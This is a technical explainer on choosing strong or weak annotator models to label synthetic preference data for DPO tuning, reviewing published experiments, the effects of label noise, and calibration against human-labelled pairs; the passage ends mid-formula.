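# Choosing between strong and weak annotator models for synthetic preference data

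## What an annotator model does, and what makes one strong or weak

Preference tuning is a late stage of training that aims to improve the responses of a language model that can already follow instructions. For each prompt, the training data contain two responses and a label showing which is better. People once supplied all of these labels. Developers now often use a second language model, the annotator, to supply them, and call the result synthetic preference data. The model that learns from the labels is called the student.

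The main attraction of annotator models is their low price. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. Prices also vary between annotator models, which range from models with 125 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) to commercial frontier models whose providers charge for every request. A developer with many unlabelled pairs therefore has to decide how much to spend on labelling them.

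### One prompt through the pipeline

One prompt is enough to show the steps. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) reprints it from a public dataset of human preferences. A user asks what kind of vegetables offer the most health benefits.

The pipeline starts with two responses. Response A disclaims medical knowledge, then guesses that kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage are good sources of vitamins and fibre. Response B asks, "Most health benefits, or more specifically, most nutrients?" *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) outlines a procedure in which both responses come from the student before tuning. Many pipelines instead use responses from a pool of other models. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open recipe for this stage of training, found that adding some of the student's own responses gave better results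 than using other models' responses alone.

Next the annotator reads the prompt and both responses and picks one. Tao and Li used OPT-125M, a very small model that they had first trained on human choices, and it picked A. The crowd worker who labelled the pair for the original dataset had picked B. Tao and Li also scored both responses with a large separate reward model, as a stand-in for human judgement. This score, called the gold reward, was 6.82 for A and 3.25 for B, so it is hard to count the annotator's disagreement with the crowd worker as a mistake.

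The pipeline then stores a preference pair, made up of the prompt, A as the chosen response, and B as the rejected one. Often it stores nothing else, so a close verdict looks the same in the data as an obvious one. Finally, tuning makes A more probable relative to B in the student's output, and does the same for every other pair.

### Bradley-Terry and the DPO loss

The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

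$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good response $y$ is, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. If the two vegetable scores were rewards on this scale, people would prefer A about 97% of the time.

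The older way to use such labels has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to push the student towards high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and show that the student that solves it exactly, $\pi$, satisfies

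$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

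$y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the student from before tuning. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all stored pairs. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the frozen copy. A common value is 0.1.

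At the start, the student and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on the vegetable pair is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training then makes A twice as likely and B half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. If the annotator had picked B, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.765. The annotator's verdict only determines which response the formula treats as preferred, so a doubtful verdict carries the same weight as a confident one.

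The gradient, which sets the size and direction of each training update, makes this a little worse. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair gets more weight the more the student's current probabilities contradict its label. This is useful when the labels are correct, because training then concentrates on the pairs the student gets wrong. But this also means that a mislabelled pair gains weight as the student learns from the rest of the data to rank it correctly.

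### Three kinds of annotator

The easiest kind to set up is a prompted judge, a general language model instructed through a prompt. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) gives the standard form. The prompt contains a conversation, a written principle (for instance, choose the less harmful response) and two options, (A) and (B). The researchers take the probability the model assigns to each option and rescale the two so that they sum to one. Lee and colleagues do the same with the tokens "1" and "2", which gives a soft label such as 0.6 against 0.4. They average over both display orders to offset position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. A judge can also return only its choice, without probabilities, or rate responses one aspect at a time. In *Tulu 3*, GPT-4o rates four responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.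 The response with the highest mean becomes the chosen one, and the pipeline draws the rejected one at random from those with lower means.

A trained scorer returns a number for each response. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, take a small pretrained model, bypass its last layer and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the whole model on human-labelled pairs with the loss $-\log \sigma(s_c - s_r)$, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the responses people chose and rejected. For a new pair, they label the higher-scoring response as chosen and use the difference between the scores as a measure of confidence. The model scores each response separately, so display order cannot affect it. Unlike a prompted judge, it needs human labels to learn from.

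The third kind is a tuned policy, "policy" being the word from reinforcement learning for a model that generates responses. This is what OPT-125M was in the vegetable example. Tao and Li fine-tuned it on the responses people had preferred, kept a copy, and then ran DPO on the human-labelled pairs. To label a new pair they compute, for each response,

$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

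where $\pi_w$ is the small model after DPO and $\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}$ is the copy from before it. This is the reward formula from the DPO derivation without the $Z(x)$ term, and researchers call it the implicit reward. It measures how much more likely preference tuning has made a response. The response with the higher value becomes the chosen one. The model never writes out a verdict, and labelling takes both copies.

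### From 2022 to current practice

In *Constitutional AI*, a prompted judge labelled 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while people labelled 135,296 for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels for summarisation. Human evaluators preferred the student trained on AI labels to its untuned starting point 71% of the time, against 73% for the student trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions on four aspects and wrote a critique of each. *Tulu 3* adapted that pipeline a year later with newer models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which reports on the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, mixes two sources of labels for its chat model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged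 125,000 of the pairs. Another 125,000 were labelled without an annotator, by a rule that takes the response from Qwen3-32B as chosen and the one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. A further 10,000 pairs cover conversations of several turns. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer open model whose developers reused the Olmo team's rule-labelled pairs for reasoning.

### Strong and weak compared with what

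Most papers use "strong" and "weak" to refer to model size. Size alone is a poor guide, because an annotator is strong or weak relative to several things.

One way to judge an annotator's strength is to compare it with the student, the model trained on its labels. Lee and colleagues mostly used the Large version of Google's PaLM 2 to label for a student built on the Extra-Small version. In one run they used Extra-Small as the annotator, which made it weaker than Large but equal to its student. Tao and Li used OPT-125M to label for students of up to 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times its size.

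An annotator's performance also depends on the responses it compares. A tiny model does well when one response is clearly better, and even GPT-4 is less consistent when neither is. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 the same question ten times about each of 200 pairs. On the half where OPT-125M agreed with the human label, GPT-4's more frequent answer took 84% of the votes on average. On the half where OPT-125M disagreed, it took 66%, and the lowest possible share is 50%. The gap in quality between the responses explains much of this difference. Where OPT-125M and the humans agreed, the response they chose scored an average of 2.27 points higher in gold reward than the other response. Where they disagreed, OPT-125M's choice scored 0.36 points lower.

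An annotator's strength also depends on the task. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video company Bilibili built preference data for a small chat model. A trained scorer ranked the responses to writing prompts, but people constructed and marked the pairs that teach constraints such as length limits. For prompted judges, Lee and colleagues found that detailed rating instructions and worked examples improved agreement with humans only on some tasks.

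This makes it hard to rank OPT-125M, which was trained on human labels, against GPT-4, which was only prompted. GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, had far more knowledge of nutrition and other subjects. But OPT-125M had trained on tens of thousands of choices by the same pool of crowd workers whose preferences the labels were meant to match, while GPT-4 had to infer those preferences from a short instruction. In that experiment, the small model's labels produced a slightly better student. A frontier model of 2026 has an even larger advantage in knowledge, but whether it also predicts a given group of raters' preferences better depends a good deal on how well the prompt describes those preferences.

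### Random and systematic error

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI labelling as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that a model does. The two probabilities can differ, and the harm depends heavily on how they differ.

Random errors are unrelated to any feature of the responses. For example, Tao and Li gave GPT-4 a pair about a snorkeller who asks why anyone would wear a life jacket underwater. In ten trials, GPT-4 chose each response five times, so the label from a single query would have depended on luck. Over many such pairs, the errors push the student in no common direction and largely cancel out, but they still weaken the signal. All pairs carry equal weight at the start of DPO, so if a share $e$ of the labels flips at random, the average push on the student shrinks to $1-2e$ of what it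 would be with clean labels. With 20% of labels flipped, 60% of the push remains, and more pairs can help make up the loss.

An annotator's errors are systematic when they depend on a feature of the response, most familiarly its length. The GPT judge used for *Olmo 3* tended to prefer longer responses. If such a judge picks the longer response even when the shorter one is better, its mistakes all favor length, and training on more pairs only reinforces the student's wordiness.

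"Mistake" here means disagreement with a human label, and human labels can be wrong. When OPT-125M disagreed with the crowd workers, the gold reward was higher for the model's pick in 44.3% of cases, including the vegetable pair. The gold reward is also a model's output, so it cannot settle who was right, but an annotator may be wrong less often than it disagrees with human labels.

### A running example

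A hypothetical company wants to tune a student model with 8 billion parameters. It has 100,000 unlabelled pairs of responses and another 500 that people have labelled. The 500 are its calibration set, which it uses to test annotators and keeps out of training. It can choose between a cheaper annotator that agrees with people on 65% of pairs and a stronger one that agrees on 80% but costs 20 times as much per pair. These figures are invented, but 65% is plausible, since OPT-125M matched the human label on 60.6% of pairs in Tao and Li's main experiment.

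Over the full set, the cheap annotator's labels would differ from people's on about 35,000 pairs, and the strong one's on about 20,000. If every difference were a random flip, the initial push on the student would be 30% of its size with error-free labels for the cheap annotator and 60% for the strong one. The company would pay 20 times as much for twice the push per pair. This comparison doesn't hold if, say, 10,000 of the cheap annotator's differences come from a bias toward long responses, because labelling more pairs with the same annotator would repeat that bias.

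## How much the annotator's strength matters to the tuned model

Paying 20 times as much per label makes sense only if better labels produce a better student. Researchers can test this directly by changing only the annotator, keeping the prompts, responses, student and tuning method fixed, and comparing the resulting students. Such experiments have had mixed results. On everyday conversations, an annotator with 125 million parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion, but on questions about images, a larger annotator helped more reliably.

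### One student, five sources of labels

Tao and Li used OPT-1.3B as the student and HH-RLHF as the data. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of conversations in which crowd workers picked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. Dropping long examples left about 100,000 pairs, which they split in half. They trained the small annotators on the first half, using its human labels. They hid the human labels on the second half and had each annotator label the pairs instead. They then tuned a fresh copy of the student on each set of labels and scored its outputs with the gold reward model.

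| Source of the labels | How it learned what to prefer | Student's gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Written instructions | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | Training on human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | Training on human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | Training on human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | A prompt | 4.52 |

The untuned student scored about 2.2, and the students tuned on the five sets of labels scored 2.3 to 2.7 points higher. The best and worst of them differed by only 0.39. Making the trained annotator 64 times larger, from OPT-125M to Llama-3-8B, added 0.07 to the student's score.

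The differences in the table are too small to rank the annotators, even though GPT-4 comes last. Tao and Li also tried two other annotators of about OPT-125M's size. The same student scored 4.55 with labels from GPT-Neo-125M and 4.87 with labels from Pythia-160M. That gap of 0.32 between two tiny annotators is larger than the 0.13 that separates the three trained annotators in the table.

They also repeated the comparison between OPT-125M and the crowd workers on five other random splits of the data. The average rewards were 4.81 for OPT-125M and 4.67 for the crowd workers, and the reported variances were 0.12 and 0.14. If these are ordinary variances, a single run typically lands about 0.35 from its average, so two runs could easily differ by 0.39 by chance. Another of their experiments also suggests that chance affects the scores. When they varied how much of the data went to the student,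 the student with the most human-labelled pairs scored lowest of the human-labelled group, at 4.37.

On this task and with this student, annotators of very different sizes gave results too close to tell apart, so the experiment doesn't show that OPT-125M is a better annotator than GPT-4. The student's size mattered far more. With OPT-125M as the annotator in both cases, replacing the 1.3-billion-parameter student with a 13-billion-parameter one raised the gold reward from 4.84 to 6.91.

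GPT-4 was also the only model in the table not trained on HH-RLHF labels. A fair test of size would need either a prompted Llama-3-8B or a GPT-4 fine-tuned on the same 50,000 pairs. Without one of these, the first three model rows show the effect of size, while the last shows the effect of prompting instead of training.

### Separating the labels from the fine-tuning

Another objection is that the student would probably have made some of its 2.3 to 2.7 point gain over the untuned model by imitating almost any reasonable response. Before DPO, Tao and Li used supervised fine-tuning to train the student to imitate the responses the annotator had chosen, so the annotator's verdicts entered the pipeline twice. If most of the gain has nothing to do with the labels, it is no surprise that different annotators produce similar gains.

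Their appendix partly answers this. Without the fine-tuning step, OPT-125M's labels still improved the student by 1.61 points and human labels by 1.55. So DPO alone produces a good part of the gain, and the two sources of labels remain close. Fine-tuning adds roughly another point.

A second control shows that the labels matter when they are bad enough. Tao and Li took a random 39.4% of the pairs, reversed every human label, and ran both steps. The student's gold reward fell to 1.53, which is 0.69 below the untuned model.

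Afzali and colleagues exclude the gain from fine-tuning by measuring the share of test prompts on which the student's response gets a higher reward after preference tuning than after fine-tuning alone. A share of 50% means that preference tuning added nothing. They repeated Tao and Li's method with OPT-125M as the annotator and four OPT students of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. On HH-RLHF, the students averaged 61.2% with OPT-125M's labels and 59.9% with human labels, which agrees with the original finding.

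On summaries of Reddit posts, however, students tuned on OPT-125M's labels averaged 50.0%, against 55.2% with human labels. Tao and Li had found that the small annotator's labels beat human labels on the same dataset at every student size, and both teams graded the summaries with the same reward model. The most likely explanation is that the teams used different baselines. If OPT-125M's choices helped the student mostly during fine-tuning, Tao and Li's measure would include that help and the later one would not. The teams also used different training settings, so this isn't certain. Labels from a newer small annotator, Qwen2.5-0.5B, again roughly matched human labels when used to tune Qwen students of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scoring 68.1% against 67.3% on conversations and 58.7% against 58.1% on summaries.

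This partly answers the complaint that the OPT models, which date from 2022, are too old to be informative, since the match between small-model labels and human labels also holds for more recent small models. But the human labels came from crowd workers, and none of the Qwen runs used a frontier model as annotator, so they can't show what a strong annotator would have added.

### Why 60.6% agreement was enough

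OPT-125M agreed with the crowd workers on only 60.6% of pairs. If its errors had been random, they should have hurt the student badly, because the average training signal would have shrunk to 21% of its size with clean labels. Tao and Li tested this by flipping a random 39.4% of the human labels, which gives the same rate of agreement. The student trained on those labels reached 3.91, compared with 4.84 for the one trained on OPT-125M's labels.

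That difference of 0.93 is more than twice the spread across the five sources in the table. It comes entirely from which pairs were mislabeled. OPT-125M mostly disagreed with people on close pairs, while the random flips fell on both close and obvious pairs.

They also trained students on each part of the data separately. Using only the pairs where OPT-125M and the humans agreed gave a reward of 4.78, so removing the disagreements didn't help. Removing the random flips raised the reward from 3.91 to 4.57. Surprisingly, a student trained only on the pairs where OPT-125M contradicted the humans still gained 1.79 points over the untuned model. The student trained only on randomly reversed labels, with about as many pairs and the same 0% agreement with humans, scored below the untuned model.

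A small calculation makes sense of this. Let $p$ be the share of pairs on which an annotator agrees with people. Let $g_a$ be the average response gap, in gold reward, on those pairs. Let $g_d$ be the average lead of the human choice on the remaining pairs. The share of the human labels' quality signal that the annotator keeps is

$$K = \frac{p\,g_a - (1-p)\,g_d}{p\,g_a + (1-p)\,g_d}$$

The numerator is the average lead of the annotator's chosen responses over its rejected ones, and the denominator is the same average for the human labels. When errors are equally likely on all pairs, $g_a$ equals $g_d$ and $K$ reduces to $2p-1$, as it does for random errors. For OPT-125M, $g_a$ was 2.27 and $g_d$ was 0.36, which gives $K = 1.23/1.52$, or 81%. Random errors at the same rate would have given 21%.

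DPO gives close and obvious pairs the same weight, but a wrong label on a close pair lowers quality only slightly, because it pushes the student towards a response that is nearly as good. The 81% calls for some caution because the same reward model measured the gaps and graded the students, so any quirk in its scoring affects both.

The hypothetical company would lose much less signal with either annotator if the errors fell only on close pairs. Its cheap annotator agrees with people on 65% of pairs and its strong one on 80%, and under random errors these kept 30% and 60% of the signal. Suppose instead that 30,000 of the 100,000 pairs have a clear winner, with a response gap ten times that of the other 70,000, and that both annotators get every clear pair right. To match their overall agreement rates, the cheap annotator must get 35,000 of the close pairs right, which is no better than chance,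 and the strong one must get 50,000 right. The cheap annotator then keeps 81% of the signal and the strong one 89%.

So with the same two agreement rates, the strong annotator could provide twice as much signal per pair as the weak one, or only a tenth more. To tell which, the company also needs to know which pairs the weak annotator mislabels.

### The 52.1% measurement

Afzali and colleagues cast doubt on whether annotators trained by Tao and Li's method reach even 60% agreement with human labels. When they trained OPT-125M as a tuned policy, it matched those labels on 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs, barely better than chance. The same model trained as a scorer matched 63.8% and took about half as long to train. Results for Qwen2.5-0.5B were similar, at 52.6% as a policy and 63.2% as a scorer.

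Some of the gap between 52.1% and 60.6% could come from the amount of training data. Tao and Li trained their annotator on about 50,000 labelled pairs, while Afzali and colleagues trained theirs on 30% of a smaller set, about 21,000. They also trained for five passes over the data instead of one.

A more basic uncertainty is how they scored the responses. Their appendix gives the implicit reward, but their main text describes choosing the response to which the tuned model gives the higher probability. The second method would be much worse, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every added token and short responses tend to win. An annotator scored this way could easily fall to near-chance accuracy on a dataset where length and quality aren't correlated.

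The low figure is also hard to reconcile with the students' results. If 52.1% of the labels were right and the errors were random, the net training signal would be only about 4% as strong as with fully correct labels. Yet in the same set of experiments, students tuned by this method on HH-RLHF did as well as those tuned on human labels. The errors may have been almost entirely on close pairs, much of DPO's effect on these students may depend very little on the labels, or the 52.1% may not describe the labels the students learned from. The two descriptions of the scoring make the last explanation quite plausible, but they don't settle it.

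Tao and Li ran their own comparison of the two kinds of annotator. The student scored 4.84 with labels from OPT-125M as a tuned policy and 4.86 with labels from the same model trained as a scorer. Either the two annotators were about equally accurate in that setup, or a sizeable gap in accuracy did not affect the student.

The trained scorer looks like the safer choice of annotator today. It is simpler and faster to train, and it was well ahead in the one direct measurement of agreement. The 52.1% figure is a good reason to check any annotator against human labels before using it, but a weaker reason to dismiss the result that small annotators can work.

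### Two cases where the stronger annotator helped

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) tuned LLaVA 1.6-7B, an open model that answers questions about images. They used online DPO, in which the student writes new responses throughout training and the annotator judges each new pair as it appears. One annotator was LLaVA 1.6-34B, and the other was the student itself.

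The 34B annotator was clearly more accurate than the 7B one. On held-out pairs from one dataset, its verdicts matched the existing labels 90.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the 7B annotator. On a second dataset, the figures were 93.9% and 81.9%. This difference carried over to the tuned models to some degree. Amirloo and colleagues report that tuning with the 7B annotator could improve overall performance, but the 34B annotator seemed to bring more consistent improvements across benchmarks.

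Even the strong annotator's results were mixed. With prompts and images from the RLHF-V dataset, online DPO with the 34B annotator raised a score for avoiding invented details from 2.71 to 3.27, but lowered the score on a test of knowledge and visual reasoning from 43.9 to 41.0. With prompts from another dataset, POVID, the same annotator raised the first score only to 2.94 and left the second almost unchanged at 43.3. The choice of prompts evidently affected the student a good deal, even with the same annotator.

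The image study differs from the HH-RLHF experiment in ways that would favour a strong annotator. Neither annotator was specially trained on the preferences, so each relied on its general ability. The annotators also had to check claims against a picture, which a larger model does better. Finally, both responses in a pair came from the same student, so they were often similar. Amirloo and colleagues note that such pairs may carry a weak signal about invented details. Each close pair matters less on its own, but when nearly all the pairs are close, an annotator that can't tell the responses apart provides few useful labels.

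The other case is the summarisation experiment by Lee and colleagues. Human raters preferred the tuned student to its starting model 71% of the time when PaLM 2 Large had supplied the labels, and 68% of the time when PaLM 2 Extra-Small had. The weaker annotator therefore gave most of the benefit that the stronger one did. This result is more informative than its size suggests, because the starting model was already fine-tuned and the raters were people.

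Lee and colleagues then had the same small annotator rate each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, instead of labelling pairs in advance to train a reward model. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the annotator gave each one. Raters preferred the resulting student to the starting point 74% of the time, and to the student trained on the small annotator's pair labels 60% of the time.

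Changing the method added six points to the small annotator's result, and changing to the large annotator added three. Part of the reason may be that a reward model learns from the student's early responses and becomes less reliable as the student changes. An annotator that scores responses directly avoids this problem. The method can't replace labelling a stored set of pairs, because the annotator has to run throughout training, but the comparison still helps estimate how much a larger annotator alone might add.

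### What in-domain training buys

Once an annotator has been trained on human labels from the same source as the test data, using a larger model seems to add little. Afzali and colleagues trained scorers from the Qwen2.5 family on human labels and measured their agreement with people, averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries. Agreement was 62.5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter scorer and 65.7% for the 7-billion-parameter scorer. Training OPT-125M on 30% of the data instead of 10% raised its average agreement on the conversation data from 60.4% to 64.8%. Tripling the labels thus added 4.4 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points added by a 14-fold increase in model size.

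This helps explain the flat results in Tao and Li's table. If a much larger trained annotator agrees with people only about three points more often, the student has little to gain from it.

The content of the annotator's training data matters too. In another experiment, Afzali and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B as the annotator throughout and varied the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels used to train it. The annotator then labelled a balanced set of pairs for a 7-billion-parameter student. With Tao and Li's labelling method, the student beat its fine-tuned baseline on 54.8% of helpfulness prompts when 20% of the annotator's training labels concerned helpfulness, 58.9% when half did, and 62.4% when 80% did.

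A scorer trained on one kind of preference pair may not do as well on another. Amirloo and colleagues trained scorers from LLaVA 1.6-7B on individual preference datasets and tested them on held-out pairs from all three datasets. The figures below give the share of pairs on which each scorer and each prompted judge matched the existing label.

| Annotator | VLFeedback | RLHF-V | POVID |
|---|---|---|---|
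| 7B scorer trained on VLFeedback | 82% | 53% | 76% |
| 7B scorer trained on POVID | 59% | 34% | 99% |
| 7B prompted judge | 79% | 82% | 93% |
| 34B prompted judge | 91% | 94% | 99% |

The scorer trained on POVID was almost perfect on POVID and much worse than chance on RLHF-V. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognise the original, unedited text. In POVID, the original is a good response, and GPT-4V inserted mistakes into it to make the rejected one. In RLHF-V, the original is a model's flawed response, which people corrected to make the chosen one, so a scorer that prefers unedited text picks the wrong response. When Amirloo and colleagues used this scorer as the reward for reinforcement learning, the student's responses collapsed.

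The trained scorers were slightly more accurate than prompted judges of the same size on the datasets they were trained on, but much less accurate on other datasets. On VLFeedback, the scorer trained on that dataset beat the prompted judge of the same size by three points, and the 34B judge beat both. However, GPT-4V rather than people supplied the rankings in VLFeedback, so accuracy there partly measures agreement with GPT-4V.

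Afzali and colleagues found the same limit with text. They used their in-domain Qwen2.5-0.5B annotator for online DPO on a 3-billion-parameter student. With Tao and Li's approach, the student beat its fine-tuned baseline on 56.3% of HH-RLHF prompts, compared with 85.3% with a ready-made external reward model. On summaries, the figures were 44.1% and 66.9%. Both annotators had about half a billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap. The in-domain annotator had learned from a fixed set of older responses, and the student's new responses were quite different. Some of the external model's advantage may also come from its scores agreeing more closely with those of the evaluator, which was another reward model.

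The hypothetical company has 500 human-labelled pairs and needs them for testing. The smallest training set Tao and Li tried for OPT-125M, about 6,250 pairs, was enough for the student to score 4.31, close to the 4.37 from human labels. Afzali and colleagues found that 10% of their data, about 7,000 pairs, was too little, with only 56.7% agreement on the combined dataset. To copy these experiments, the company would need to collect many times more labels. Otherwise it could train on a public dataset and hope that the preferences carry over, or use a prompted judge. For a prompted judge, the image results are the better guide, and they favour spending more on a stronger annotator.

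### How the student was graded

The apparent effect of annotator strength depends partly on which reward model scores the student. Tao and Li checked their comparison of OPT-125M and crowd-worker labels with two other reward models. Their main reward model scored the smallest student higher when it was trained on OPT-125M's labels (4.84) than on crowd-worker labels (4.63). One alternative slightly reversed the order, 0.30 to 0.31, and the other gave OPT-125M's labels a wider lead, 9.63 to 8.67. The scales differ, so the sizes of these gaps can't be compared, but a solid lead should hold under all three reward models. For the three larger students, OPT-125M's labels led under all three.

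GPT-4 also compared students tuned on the two sets of labels, using 100 prompts, and the win rates were near 50%. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage for one set of labels.

The measure used by Afzali and colleagues is itself noisy. For what appears to be the same OPT-1.3B student with human labels on HH-RLHF, they report 64.4% in one experiment and 71.5% in another. Most of the differences they report between annotators are smaller than this 7.1-point gap. They also caution that large students start from a stronger baseline, which leaves less room for improvement. A flat result for a large student may therefore be weak evidence about its labels.

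Human ratings of the student tuned on GPT-4's labels would matter most to a developer, but none of this grading includes them. Tao and Li scored that student with a reward model, whose scores can differ from human judgments, so human raters might have ranked it first. Lee and colleagues did use human raters and found a modest advantage for the larger annotator.

### Where the task leaves room for a better annotator

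On some tasks even human labels barely improve the student, so two annotators of very different quality could easily look the same. This happens with Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset where votes on Reddit comments serve as the human preference labels. Lee and colleagues found that neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement on it once they corrected for length. Afzali and colleagues tested four of its forums, including ones on baking and philosophy, and found that students tuned on human labels beat their baseline 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for students tuned on a small model's labels.

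HH-RLHF leaves more room than this for a stronger annotator to help, but not much. The 7-billion-parameter scorer agreed with the dataset's human labels only about 67% of the time, even after training on them. Much of the remaining disagreement may come from people disagreeing with each other, which a stronger annotator can't predict. Image questions are different because many have a checkable answer, and the larger model got noticeably more of them right.

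By the same reasoning, annotator strength should matter more for mathematics, code and long agent tasks. A small annotator that can't follow a proof has to judge it by its length, format and tone, and a wrong proof can look much like a right one. Two responses may then differ greatly in quality in a way that only a strong annotator can see, whereas on HH-RLHF the small model mostly missed small differences. This is an inference, since none of the four sets of experiments tests these tasks separately or compares a small trained annotator with a frontier model newer than GPT-4.

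## Testing candidate annotators on human-labelled pairs

A developer can find out which pairs an annotator gets wrong by running it on pairs that people have already labelled. This takes much less compute than tuning a student for every candidate. But the result depends heavily on where the pairs come from and how much the people who labelled them agree.

### Building the calibration set

The best test pairs use the pipeline's own prompts and responses from the models that will supply the training data. Testing on other pairs can rank annotators in the wrong order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the model being trained. They tested each on both kinds of pairs, using a separate reward model to determine the correct rankings. The reward model trained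 only on UltraFeedback ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the model being trained. The one trained only on that model's responses ranked 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the model's own pairs correctly. The first was therefore 13 points ahead on UltraFeedback but 7 points behind on the responses it would have to judge during training.

The hypothetical company should therefore draw its 500 pairs at random from the same pool as its 100,000 unlabelled ones. If an important task is rare in that pool, the company can add extra pairs for that task and give them less weight when it computes the overall figure.

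Human labellers should also answer the same question as the annotator model. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a computer science course label 720 pairs from Anthropic's conversation data in two ways. They chose the better response, or neither, and at another time rated each response from 1 to 5. When the same person judged the same pair both ways, the two formats gave the same preference only 60% of the time.

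Collecting three human labels per pair shows roughly whether the choice was obvious or a toss-up, which a single label can't, because a 3–0 vote suggests a wider gap between the responses than a 2–1 vote. The main drawback is the time this takes. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers differed clearly and 10.4 minutes when they were similar. At that pace, three labels on each of 500 pairs would take about 180 to 260 hours, though short chat responses should go faster.

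Labellers also need a "no preference" option, which Dsouza and Kovatchev's labellers used 20% of the time. Without it, many of those labels would be random, and the annotator would lose points by chance. If the company drops the ties, its test set becomes easier than its training data, so it is better to keep them and report them separately. Ties can also reveal bias. If people see no difference in quality and the annotator still picks the longer response in 80 of 100 cases, something related to length is probably deciding its choices.

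### How human disagreement caps the score

Dsouza and Kovatchev had two people judge each pair, and they gave the same answer 59% of the time. Agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice. Feng and colleagues cite human agreement rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two older sets of comparisons.

This disagreement between people limits how well any annotator can do. Suppose a share $m$ of people, at least half, prefer the same response in a pair. The best possible annotator picks that response and agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability $m$. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. If people agree with each other 66% of the time overall, the ceiling for an annotator tested against single labels is between 66% and 78%. It is 78% if opinion divides about 78 to 22 on every pair, and 66% if everyone agrees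 on 32% of the pairs and opinion is evenly divided on the rest.

The company's strong annotator, at 80%, would be above that ceiling. It could reach 80% against single labels only if people agreed with each other at least 68% of the time. Using a majority vote as the label can raise the ceiling. If people split 78–22 on every pair, the majority of three people matches the more popular choice 88% of the time, and the majority of five matches it 93% of the time. Extra labels don't help on evenly split pairs, because neither choice is more popular.

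Disagreement among human labellers also shrinks the measured differences between annotators. With the same 78–22 split, an annotator that picks the popular response 90% of the time scores 72% against single labels, and one that picks it 80% of the time scores 67%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to less than six points.

For this reason an agreement figure means little without the agreement between people on the same pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for a different problem, agreement by chance:

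$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

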